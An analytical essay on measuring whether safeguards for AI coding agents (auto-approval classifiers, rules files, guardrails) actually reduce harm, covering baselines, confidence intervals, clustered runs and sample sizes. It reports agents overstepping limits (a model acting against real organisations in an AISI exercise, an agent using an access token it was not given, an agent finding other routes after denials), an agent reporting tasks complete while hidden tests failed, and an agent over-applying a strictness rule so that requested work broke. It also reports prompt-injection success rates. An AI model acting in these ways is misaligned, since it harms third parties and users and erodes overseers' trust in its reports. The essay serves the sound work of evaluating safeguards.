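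OpenAI's launch figures for Auto-review illustrate the difference between a catch rate and an effect. The 90.3%, 99.3% and 96.1% all come from test sets of harmful cases, with no arm in which the agent ran without the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues correctly label them as recall and claim no percentage reduction in harm. They do compare interruptions, reporting that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode. This fits their snapshot of 10,000 actions, which had 720 stops in manual mode and 3 with Auto-review. In the same snapshot, the reviewer denied 7 actions, so it stopped at most 7 harmful actions in 10,000.

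In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) included the missing comparison by running agents both with no approval step and with auto mode. They used SABER, a benchmark of legitimate development requests that lead to damage if the agent carries them out naively. The agent caused harm in 19.7% of tasks with no approval step and 14.8% with auto mode, a reduction of 4.9 percentage points, or 25%. Auto mode blocked at least one command in 48.6% of tasks, so a check can intervene in nearly half of tasks while reducing the rate of harm by only a quarter.

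That 25% is a rough estimate. The agent without approvals ran in the benchmark's own harness and auto mode ran in Claude Code, so the harness changed along with the safeguard. The classifier ran on an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Anthropic's own model might do better. Each system attempted each task once, and the 95% intervals overlap (16.6% to 23.1% without approvals, 12.2% to 18.0% with auto mode). Wu and colleagues also have an interest in the result, because they are promoting a rival check.

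In the study's second benchmark, the harm is hidden inside a tool that the user asks the agent to run. In the same harness, the agent damaged a protected file in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks with no approvals and in 94.1% with a guardrail model called TS-Guard. TS-Guard blocked the harmful command in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks, even though it blocked 38.9% of all commands in the benchmark. A count of its blocks would have made it look like the strictest safeguard in the study. It may have stopped the agent from inspecting the tool before running it, which would explain why the agent did worse.

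### Compared with what?

"Without the safeguard" can mean several things. Suppose an agent proposes 100 clearly dangerous commands and an approval check lets 11 run. The figure below for typical approval is close to what Anthropic found with its paid testers, but the figures for the sandbox and the careful reviewer are invented.

| What the check replaces | Dangerous commands that run | Change with the check |
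|---|---:|---:|
| No check at all | 100 | 89% fewer |
| Typical approval | 86 | 87% fewer |
| A sandbox | 30 | 63% fewer |
| A careful reviewer | 5 | More than twice as many |

The check performs identically in every row, and only the comparison changes.

Anthropic has a reasonable case for choosing typical approval as its comparison, because a safeguard's practical effect depends on what people would otherwise do, and many of them would not read each command. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules that pre-approve some shell commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. For such users, the realistic alternative to auto mode is often no check. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves,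 which is consistent with a claim about typical users.

Careful reviewers may also be rarer than developers think. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their generated code said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers in safety-critical work reported doing this more often than others for six of the seven types of action. Because these are self-reports, we can't calculate a miss rate from them, but they are a reason to doubt that developers who read code closely also read permission prompts closely.

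Even "manual approval" is ambiguous. Zhu and colleagues found that the attack success rate rose from 29.2% to 95.6% when they let agents skip confirmation prompts. But the trials ran in containers, apparently with nobody there to answer the prompts. If so, an unanswered prompt blocked the action, and the 29.2% does not apply to a developer who clicks "approve".

A comparison can also bundle several safeguards together. In a prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. This 69% relative reduction is more direct evidence that OpenAI's safeguards work than anything in OpenAI's own launch post. However, Full Access removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer, so the reduction reflects the combined effect of both. For Claude Code, attacks almost never succeeded even with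 the check off, so auto mode could lower the rate only slightly.

### The 1,053 paid testers

In Anthropic's study, auto mode and paid testers judged the same dangerous commands, one planted in each session. A research vendor recruited the testers for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. The vendor changed only the text of the prompt, so nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose.

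Besides the totals, the announcement gives the disagreements (800 commands that only auto mode stopped, 6 that only the tester stopped). Subtraction fills in the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If these commands had been real, testers would have let 910 run and auto mode 116, a reduction of 75.4 percentage points, or 87% in relative terms. The 806 disagreements matter most in a paired comparison, and auto mode made the better decision in all but 6 of them. Chance can't explain that split, so auto mode was a much better reviewer of these commands than these testers were.

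The table can also be used to calculate how often testers and auto mode missed the same commands, which the announcement leaves out. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so they were more likely to miss the commands that its classifier missed. Software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out on his weblog that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands run. Having one of these testers check the commands that auto mode allowed would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943.

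Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits the research on browser warnings summarised in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which found that people pay less attention after repeated exposure. But fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved the planted commands, because they approved roughly 83% of them even when fresh. Their average refusal rate of 13.6% would also have been higher if the vendor had planted the commands earlier in the sessions.

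The setting may have made the testers careless, since they worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. It's hard to say which effect was stronger.

The planted commands may also have been easier for auto mode to catch than real ones. The user had probably said nothing that could justify a clearly dangerous command dropped into an unrelated session. Auto mode's typical mistake is to read too much permission into a vague request, and in March it missed 17% of Anthropic's real overeager actions, which included such cases. The announcement also doesn't give the number of distinct commands. If the vendor reused a small set of commands, the test contained far fewer than 1,053 separate problems.

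Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether every tester had about a 14% chance of noticing it, or whether 14% of them read everything and would have refused every such command. In the second case, the careful testers were better than auto mode. Planting several dangerous commands in each session would have helped distinguish the two cases, though the testers might have caught on.

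The vendor could also have compared false blocks by giving some testers an unusual but harmless command and counting how often they and auto mode refused it. The 0.4% false-block rate from March can't replace such a test, because it comes from an earlier version and from Anthropic employees' ordinary work.

Finally, the study fixed the number of dangerous attempts at one per session, so it measured how often reviewers and auto mode miss a dangerous command, but not how often an agent proposes one. Calculating completed actions requires both rates. If a real agent proposed such a command once in 10,000 sessions, reviewers like these testers would let through about 8.6 per 100,000 sessions and auto mode about 1.1. The relative reduction would still be 87%, but auto mode would prevent only about 7.5 dangerous commands per 100,000 sessions.

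### Flagged production sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to data use, and had a model grade each one for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher under manual approval at every severity level.

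This looks like a 62% reduction in harm. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and a share can fall because harm went down or because the pipeline flagged more harmless sessions. In the following invented example, harm is equally common in both modes:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 159 | 417 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 10 | 10 |
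| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of all sessions | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The pipeline could plausibly flag more harmless sessions in auto mode. Longer sessions contain more actions that might trigger a flag, and a blocked attempt could be flagged even though nothing happened. Anthropic does not say what triggers a flag. The bias could also be in the other direction. If the same 417 flagged sessions came from 400,000 auto mode sessions, the true rate of harm would be a quarter of the manual rate, and the published figures would understate the benefit.

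Publishing how many sessions each mode had, and how many of them were flagged, would rule out many of these possibilities. Anthropic would also need to grade a random sample of unflagged sessions, because the pipeline may miss different amounts of harm in the two modes.

Even with a complete count, the comparison could mislead, because auto mode was optional at the time and the people and tasks in the two groups probably differed. A cautious engineer might use auto mode for a side project and approve commands by hand when working on a live database, as Anthropic recommends. Manual sessions would then contain more production-level harm simply because more of them touched production systems.

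Suppose that, in either mode, serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions that touch production systems and 1% of the others. If 59% of the flagged manual sessions and 16% of the flagged auto mode sessions touched production, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even if auto mode had no effect. That is a large difference in the mix of work, so I would not assume it explains the whole gap. A smaller difference could still explain part of it, and Anthropic could check by comparing sessions on similar tasks.

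The same caution applies to its claim that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Developers who already let agents do a lot of their work have the most reason to adopt auto mode, and they may have been shipping more before they adopted it.

### A rules file with nothing to prevent

Researchers who run the agents themselves can avoid this kind of selection by giving every arm the same tasks. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested what a plain-text rules file changes by comparing three arms: no file, a 278-word rules file, and a neutral file of about the same length with no rules to check. Four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model) worked on small repositories he built, with the vendors' permission prompts switched off.

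Before the October 2026 run, Dhuri published his hypotheses and deposited the hidden tests and analysis code under an embargo that ended in November. He later released the step records, transcripts and scoring sheets, with keys and some private details removed. Outsiders can check his counts, which they cannot do for the tester study or the flagged sessions.

The main hypothesis was that the rules file would reduce certain kinds of bug. Automated checkers flagged 11 possible bugs without a file, 6 with the rules file and 14 with the neutral file. Dhuri read all 31 flagged passages without knowing which arm they came from and judged every one a false alarm, so the drop from 11 to 6 was not evidence that the rules had nearly halved the number of bugs. That left zero bugs in every arm, and all 56 matched pairs tied. With no bugs to prevent, the experiment could not show whether the rules file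 prevents them, and Dhuri recorded the result as inconclusive.

He also tested whether the file kept agents from crossing boundaries. In three of the four tests, an agent could send a forbidden request to a mock service, for example to a destructive administrative route. The fourth tested whether it would install an invented package. For the mock service, Dhuri built a gate, a fixed filter that blocked and logged forbidden requests. He had planned to run the no-file and rules-file arms with and without the gate, but because of a mistake in his script, they ran only with it.

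That mistake removed the comparison he needed. No forbidden request could get through in either arm, so the gate, not the file, explains why both rates were zero. The gate's log shows that agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, 3 of 45 without the file and 2 of 45 with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode. In the neutral-file arm, which ran without the gate, forbidden requests reached the mock service in 7 of 45 runs. Comparing that arm with the others would mix up the effect of the file with the effect of the gate.

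The four boundary hypotheses were left undecided because each arm had only 15 runs, and Dhuri had required 20 in advance. He found the script error in November and listed it with his other departures from the plan. A summary reporting only "zero crossings with the rules file" would have been accurate but badly misleading.

In one smaller result, OpenCode found an access token that it had not been given for the task. The token reached the service in all 5 runs without a file, 4 of 5 with the neutral file and none of 5 with the rules file. Comparing the three arms suggests that the rules changed OpenCode's behaviour and that merely adding a file did not. However, five runs per arm is very few, and the gate blocked one further attempt under the rules file.

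This kind of placebo is useful for testing other safeguards too. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied guardrails that predict an action's consequences before the agent takes it. Some of the safety gains persisted when the researchers corrupted the predictions. If they had only compared agents with and without the guardrail, those gains would have seemed to come from accurate predictions.

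### What a safeguard costs in useful work

An agent that does nothing completes no unsafe actions, so a reduction in harm means little without a measure of how much work the agent still does. The largest effect in Dhuri's study was on the agents' ordinary tasks. With the rules file, Codex's average score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. It scored 100% with the neutral file, so the extra text alone did not cause the drop.

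The cause was a rule meant to make code safer. Under it, any handler that might receive the same request twice, such as a payment call, had to require an "idempotency key", a label that lets the service recognise a repeat. Codex applied the rule to routes where the task had not specified a key. The hidden tests sent no key, so Codex's code rejected their requests. The other three agents read the same file and lost less than 2.5 points each.

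Codex's reading was defensible, since the file's instructions also required agents to choose the strictest interpretation when in doubt. The tests reflected Dhuri's looser reading, and another author might have scored the same code as correct. But a developer who wanted the task done as written would have received broken code without warning. Codex's own tests passed, and in 11 of 36 steps it reported the task complete while fewer than half of the hidden tests passed.

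Reporting only the average across agents would have hidden much of the difference between them. The pooled loss was 7.7 points, but without Codex it was 1.3. The 31-point drop would matter to a team that uses Codex, but one that uses Claude Code could largely ignore it.

Approval checks can also reduce how much work an agent completes safely. In Wu and colleagues' SABER runs, the share of tasks completed safely fell 13.4 points, from 57.4% without approvals to 44.0% with auto mode, while the share in which the agent caused harm fell 4.9 points. The change of harness may account for some of the lost work. In another arm, run inside Claude Code with no blocking, the agent saw a summary of its file changes after each command and could undo them. It completed 54.1% of tasks safely and caused harm in 21.2%. Compared with that arm, auto mode had a safe completion rate 10.1 points lower and a harm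 rate 6.4 points lower, but the ability to undo changes makes this an imperfect baseline as well.

Stronger intervention does not always improve safety. Zhao and colleagues tested their predictions both as advice the agent could ignore and as a binding check. On office-style workflows, advice lowered one model's safety score from 76.8 to 73.4, while the binding check raised it to 85.1. With GPT-5.6-Terra, the binding check raised safety from 72.5 to 78.3 but lowered task completion from 89.8 to 85.2. Averaged over the models, the binding check used 6.3 times as many tokens per task as running without predictions.

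Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. For *AgentGuard* (2026), three reviewers compared 300 guarded runs of a coding agent with its behaviour without the guardrails. They recorded abnormal actions the guardrails prevented, new ones the guardrails introduced, and harmless work that was lost. In 55 of the 300 runs, the agent left feasible, harmless work unfinished because the guardrails intervened. These categories are more useful than a single net score, because a team may accept lost work more readily than new unsafe behaviour.

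### A design that would measure the effect

An evaluator who controls the sessions can randomly assign each one to an arm. With real users, a company can randomise the default. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, it could have switched a random half of eligible accounts a few weeks before the rest. It could then have compared the two halves by the default they received, whatever mode people later chose. Comparing users by the mode they chose would bring back the selection problem, because those who switch away from the default are not a random group.

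Test tasks should have the same repository, request, model and time limit in every arm. Wu and colleagues also gave each task with a hidden danger a safe twin, with an identical request and command but a tool that did no damage. Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and 3.9% of the twins, so it could not tell them apart. This is unsurprising when the difference lies in code that the classifier may never see. The test is hard for any check that reads only the command and the conversation, but it measures both misses and false blocks on matched cases, which the tester study did not do.

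Safeguards that operate together need separate switches. In this invented example, the numbers are completed unsafe actions per 1,000 sessions:

| | No approval check | Approval check |
|---|---:|---:|
| No sandbox | 40 | 8 |
| Sandbox | 10 | 6 |

The check prevents 80% of unsafe actions without a sandbox but only 40% with one, because the sandbox already stops many of the same actions. A company that compared using both safeguards with using neither would report an 85% reduction. A customer who already uses the sandbox should expect a 40% reduction from adding the check.

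Every arm of the comparison needs a log of both attempted and completed actions. In the arm without the safeguard, the classifier can run silently and record what it would have blocked, so the evaluator can count how many of those actions succeed. The arm with the safeguard shows what the agent does after a real block. Containers with fake credentials and disposable data let unsafe actions finish without hurting anyone.

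The unguarded arm must also produce some unsafe actions. Dhuri wrote in his plan that if there was less than half a bug per repository without the file, he could not refute his main hypothesis and probably could not support it. A small pilot with the safeguard off would reveal a base rate of zero in time to choose harder tasks for the full run.

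## Sample size, repeated runs and scores of zero

In March, auto mode's classifier missed 17% of the 52 real overeager actions in Anthropic's test set, which is consistent with 9 misses. One miss more or fewer would have changed the rate to 19% or 15%, and a different set of 52 actions would probably have produced a different rate. Anyone comparing the 17% with a rival's figure or a later version's needs to know how much it could have varied by chance.

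### The range around a rate

Evaluators usually express that luck as a confidence interval. The starting point is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's rate and the true one. For a rate p measured on n independent cases:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 9 misses in 52, the standard error is 5.2 percentage points. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) takes 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate as the 95% confidence interval, which here gives 7% to 28%. This method suits large samples but works badly when there are few cases or the rate is near zero. If the classifier had missed nothing, the standard error would be zero, which would wrongly imply that the classifier was certain to be perfect.

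The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate that could plausibly have led to the result. A classifier with a true miss rate of 9.4% would miss 4.9 of 52 actions on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1, so 9 misses is only just plausible. At a true rate of 29.7%, the average would be 15.5, with a standard deviation of 3.3, and 9 is again only just plausible. The interval is therefore about 9% to 30%. If Anthropic repeated the exercise with many fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

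The March result is consistent with a classifier that misses anywhere from one overeager action in eleven to nearly one in three. The 5.7% miss rate on 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts has a much narrower interval, 4.4% to 7.3%, though this assumes Anthropic didn't generate the attempts from a handful of templates. OpenAI reported that its agent found another way after 4 of 7 denials, and the interval for that share is much wider, at 25% to 84%.

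Two confidence intervals can overlap even when chance is unlikely to explain the difference. In Wu and colleagues' test, the agent caused harm in 19.7% of tasks without approvals and 14.8% with auto mode, and the intervals overlapped. The widths of the intervals imply about 575 tasks per arm and standard errors of 1.7 and 1.5 points. For two separate samples, Miller combines the standard errors as √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which gives 2.2 points. The interval for the reduction is then roughly 0.5 to 9.3 points. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap, though the change of harness might. The true effect could still be anything from almost nothing to nearly half of the harm.

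### No successes in 720 attacks

In July 2026 a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against agents in Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation but did not see the scenarios. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as data theft, financial fraud or credential phishing. The attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were new to every model in the results. Claude Code and Codex used the same browser tools, built by Trajectory Labs, instead of each company's own extension. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its "max" reasoning setting and the Claude models at "high".

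| Models | Setting | Attack success rate | Count that fits |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 720 each |
| The same three | Permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average | 2 of 2,160 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

The last column is partly inferred. Anthropic writes that "none of the 720 attack attempts succeeded" against the three Claude models, which could mean 720 attempts each or 720 in total (240 each). The first reading is likelier because ten runs of 72 scenarios make 720, and because 137 out of 720 rounds to 19.03%, while no whole number out of 240 does. With only 720 unguarded Claude runs in total, a single success would have been 0.14%.

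A score of zero still leaves room for a true rate above zero. If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4%, or one attack in 240.

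That bound holds only if the 720 attempts are independent, and ten runs of the same scenario rarely are. A model that detects a planted instruction on the first run will probably detect it on the other nine. If all ten runs of each scenario always gave the same result, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and the bound would be 3/72, or about 4%.

The truth is probably somewhere between the two. A common adjustment converts clustered runs into an equivalent number of independent ones:

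equivalent runs = N / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the total number of runs, k the number per scenario, and ρ the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If every score is zero, ρ has to be estimated from other tests. In Ma and colleagues' results, the targeted risk occurred in 34.4% of runs. If runs were independent, it would have occurred in all three runs of about 4% of scenarios, but it did so in 21.8%. That implies a ρ of about 0.6, although some of the correlation reflects differences between the eleven models. At 0.6, Trajectory Labs' 720 runs are equivalent to about 110 independent ones, and the bound is 2.7%.

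Miller considers a less extreme case where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. This implies a ρ of one third, so 720 runs would give as much information as 180 independent runs, and the bound would be 1.7%. Even unlimited repeats of 72 scenarios would then give only as much information as 216 independent runs. A tester who can do 720 runs learns more about the overall rate from new scenarios than from repeats, but new scenarios take work to write. Repeats are better for finding attacks that work only occasionally. An attack that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs.

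A score of zero from very few cases is almost no evidence. *CodeIPI*, a public test of prompt injection against coding agents, reports no false positives for any model in any run, but it contains only 10 harmless samples. In Dhuri's experiment, an agent's use of a stray access token fell to 0 of 5 runs with the rules file. The table gives exact solutions to the equation because the approximation 3/n is too rough for samples this small.

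| Zero result | Cases | 95% upper bound |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stray token used under Dhuri's rules file | 5 runs | 45% |
| False positives in *CodeIPI* | 10 samples | 26% |
| Attacks on a Claude model in auto mode, by scenario | 72 scenarios | 4.1% |
| The same attacks, by run | 720 runs | 0.4% |

Both bounds for auto mode apply only to the kinds of attack that Trajectory Labs included. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) relays a security researcher's claim, made in August, that an attack worked 80% of the time.

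Clustering also weakens the comparison between the two products. Each scenario ran ten times, so the 42 successes against GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review must have come from at least five scenarios. If they came from exactly five, a Claude model did better in those five and tied in the other 67. If the two models were equally safe, all five differences would favor the same model about 6% of the time, so this result would be only suggestive. With six scenarios, the figure drops to 3%. The successes were probably spread more widely, so the gap in this test is likely real. Anthropic could remove the doubt by publishing how many scenarios had at least one successful attack.

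### Almost nothing to prevent

Anthropic says it compared auto mode with unguarded models to illustrate the power of layered defences. But the unguarded models' average attack success rate was only 0.09%, so there was a floor effect: auto mode had almost no room to improve.

If the 0.09% is 2 successes in 2,160 runs, the comparison is between 2 successes without auto mode and 0 with it. Even if auto mode had no effect and each success was equally likely to occur in either arm, both would occur in the unguarded arm a quarter of the time. A seller could truthfully call the result a 100% reduction, but it would be hardly any evidence that the check helps against injections.

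If there are no successes in the guarded arm, there must be at least six in the unguarded arm for chance to be an unlikely explanation under a conventional test. At a success rate of 0.09%, six successes would take about 6,500 unguarded runs on average, three times as many as Trajectory Labs apparently ran.

The 0.09% rate without auto mode is good news about the Claude models, at least on attacks tuned to an older model. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it, because most readers would otherwise have attributed the score of zero to auto mode.

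### Nineteen actions in ten runs

Clustering can distort counts of harm as well as scores of zero. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute describes a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026 in which some agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Most of these actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

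At least one unsanctioned action occurred in 8.2% of runs, with a 95% interval of 4.5% to 14.4%. Dividing the 19 unsanctioned actions by the 122 runs gives a higher figure, 16%, because some runs had more than one. The interval is too narrow because the runs influenced one another, with later agents finding and reusing what earlier ones had left behind.

Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, and 2 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A persistent agent can add many connected actions to its model's total, and counting runs instead avoids this problem. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 2% if the two models were equally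 prone to such actions.

That calculation assumes that the runs were independent and took place under the same conditions, but neither was true in this exercise. It used two different simulated networks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within its scope. The Hacker News points out that the report does not establish that conditions were the same for the two models. It also reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol run was one of three in which agents reused something a Mythos 5 agent had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol's count might have been zero if Mythos 5 had not taken part.

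The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs. If AISI divided those runs evenly, each model had about nine, and zero in nine is compatible with a true rate as high as 28%.

Anthropic later made the like-for-like comparison that the July runs did not allow, by restarting several models from the same point in one transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 took the unsanctioned action in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The shared starting point makes this a fair comparison of what the models do from there, but the 83% can't be used to estimate how often Mythos 5 would reach that point, because every replay comes from a single transcript. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of situations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*,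 giving eight models the same 100 simulated scenarios.

The same problem of units arises in Anthropic's review of 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic found six runs in which a model had affected real organisations and grouped them into three incidents; four of the runs had hit the same organisation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August the company found a fourth incident in transcripts that the first scan had missed. A much broader search then turned up no others as severe. One outside partner had built the evaluations behind all four incidents, and in each a misconfiguration had left the model connected to the internet. The findings of the first review could therefore be counted as six events, three events or perhaps one shared fault.

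Published error bars often ignore this kind of dependence. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once he grouped the questions by passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Correcting this would make the confidence intervals 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide. For a test like Trajectory Labs', the correction is to treat all ten runs of a scenario as one group when calculating the standard error.

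### How many runs a comparison needs

Before running a comparison, an evaluator can calculate whether it has a reasonable chance of detecting the effect. That chance is the test's power, and the usual target is 80%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, estimates the sample needed with a normal approximation. For a rate of p₁ without the safeguard and p₂ with it, the standard version at the 5% significance level is:

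runs per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 combines the significance level and the power target. For a safeguard that halves the rate of unsafe runs, the formula gives:

| Base rate | Rate with the safeguard | Runs per arm | Unsafe runs expected (without, with) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 10% | about 200 | 39, 20 |
| 5% | 2.5% | about 900 | 45, 23 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 | 47, 23 |
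| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 47,000 | 47, 24 |

The last column hardly changes because it takes 60 or 70 unsafe runs to establish that the unsafe rate has halved. When unsafe runs are rarer, an evaluator needs more runs in total to observe that many. At the 0.09% rate that the unguarded Claude models averaged, this would take about 51,000 runs per arm.

These figures assume independent runs and a single comparison. If an evaluator ran each scenario ten times, with a correlation of 0.6 between runs of the same scenario, and used different scenarios in the two arms, the 4,700 would become about 30,000. Someone who makes 20 comparisons of safeguards that do nothing should expect one to look significant. *evalci* can run every pairwise comparison and adjust the results for the number of comparisons.

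### Ways to need fewer runs

Harder scenarios raise the base rate, which reduces the number of runs needed per arm from 47,000 at 0.1% to 200 at 20%. For the Claude models, evaluators could tune attacks against the versions under test instead of against Opus 4.7, but doing this for each new model takes work. The resulting percentage is also hard to apply to ordinary use, because a check that stops half of the most persuasive attacks may stop a different share of crude ones.

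A paired design runs both arms on the same scenarios and analyses the difference within each scenario. This removes the variation that arises because some scenarios are harder than others in both arms. Under Miller's formula, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference if the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2025 study by Wang in which paired analysis was several times more powerful than unpaired analysis.

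The gain from pairing is less certain when unsafe actions are rare, because it depends on the same scenarios going wrong in both arms. In the best case, every unsafe action that gets past the safeguard would also have happened without it. An evaluator would then need about 1,600 pairs to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, compared with 4,700 runs in each arm without pairing. Applying the safeguard to recorded actions from unguarded sessions comes close to this, but leaves out retries after a block. If the agent instead starts afresh in each arm, a scenario can go wrong in only one of them by chance, so pairing saves fewer runs.

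The third option is to pool data, and public competitions show how much data this can produce. In a month-long challenge with AISI in 2025, the red-teaming company Gray Swan (2025) recorded 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models misbehave, of which 62,000 succeeded. The prizes totalled $171,800, or less than $3 per success, before staff and computing costs. However, the attempts targeted only 44 harmful behaviours, and participants presumably reused what worked, so the attempts are equivalent to far fewer independent ones. The success rate of 3.4% is also an average across the 22 models, and no single model may have had that rate. Companies that pooled their safeguard tests would each need to run both arms and use the same definition of an unsafe action, so that analysts could compare the arms within each company before combining the differences.

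None of these remedies corrects wrong labels. At a base rate of 0.1%, a grader with a specificity of 98% would raise about 20 false alarms for every unsafe session, so a comparison of 47,000 runs per arm would mostly measure the grader's errors. *A Calibrated Instrument* points to a method by Feng and colleagues (2026) for calibrating an imperfect AI judge when certifying that a failure rate is below a set tolerance. Checking the grader would also require a large sample. By the rule of three, showing that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 sessions that people had labelled safe, and the grader would have to flag none of them.

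## Whether a test result holds in real use

A test result may be a poor guide to real use even if the evaluator counts correctly, labels carefully and runs plenty of cases. Repeating the same test does not fix this. Users may give the agent different work, and attackers may change their methods once they see what fails. The company may update the model or the harness. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

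### Ambiguous requests in shared systems

When auto mode launched in March, Anthropic warned in its documentation that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or if the classifier knew too little about the environment. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested those conditions a month later. Its 128 prompts covered four kinds of operations work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts varied in how precisely they were worded, how many items matched the description and how much damage a mistake could do. Each environment also contained items that were easy to confuse with the right target, such as similarly named jobs belonging to someone else.

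The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Ji and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling whole prompts, to account for several actions coming from the same prompt. Of the 253 actions, 93 fell outside the classifier's scope. Among the other 160, the classifier missed 64 of 91 unsafe actions (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 acceptable ones (31.9%).

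Ji and colleagues say that their rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17% miss rate on real overeager actions and don't show a flaw in Anthropic's measurement. They designed their tasks to be hard, and more than half of the changes the agent attempted were unsafe, which would be highly unusual in everyday work.

The labels differ too. Ji and colleagues used a fixed policy that authorised only targets matching the ticket number, owner and environment in the request. Cancelling a colleague's job is unsafe under that policy even if nobody would have noticed, whereas Anthropic's 52 cases include only actions that somebody noticed.

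The totals also differ, because the 81.0% includes unsafe actions that never reached the classifier. Anthropic appears to have run its classifier on all 52 of its cases, so the 70.3% is more comparable to its 17%. But using the 70.3% narrows the 64-point gap by only 11 points. The rest must come mostly from differences in the tasks and the labels.

Claude Opus applied the policy to each action, and a person who independently labelled 50 of the actions agreed with it on 44. None of the six disagreements involved an action on a clearly unauthorised target, so grader error probably doesn't explain much of the gap either.

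Vague wording may not be the main difficulty. The miss rate was 80.8% for the most explicit prompts and 87.8% for the vaguest, but it was lowest, at 72.7%, for prompts one step less explicit than the first group. Ji and colleagues draw no conclusion from this. The kind of task made a larger difference:

| Task | Unsafe actions | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancelling jobs | 32 | 17 | 53% |
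| Restarting services | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Deleting branches | 22 | 17 | 77% |
| Deleting stored files | 84 | 78 | 93% |
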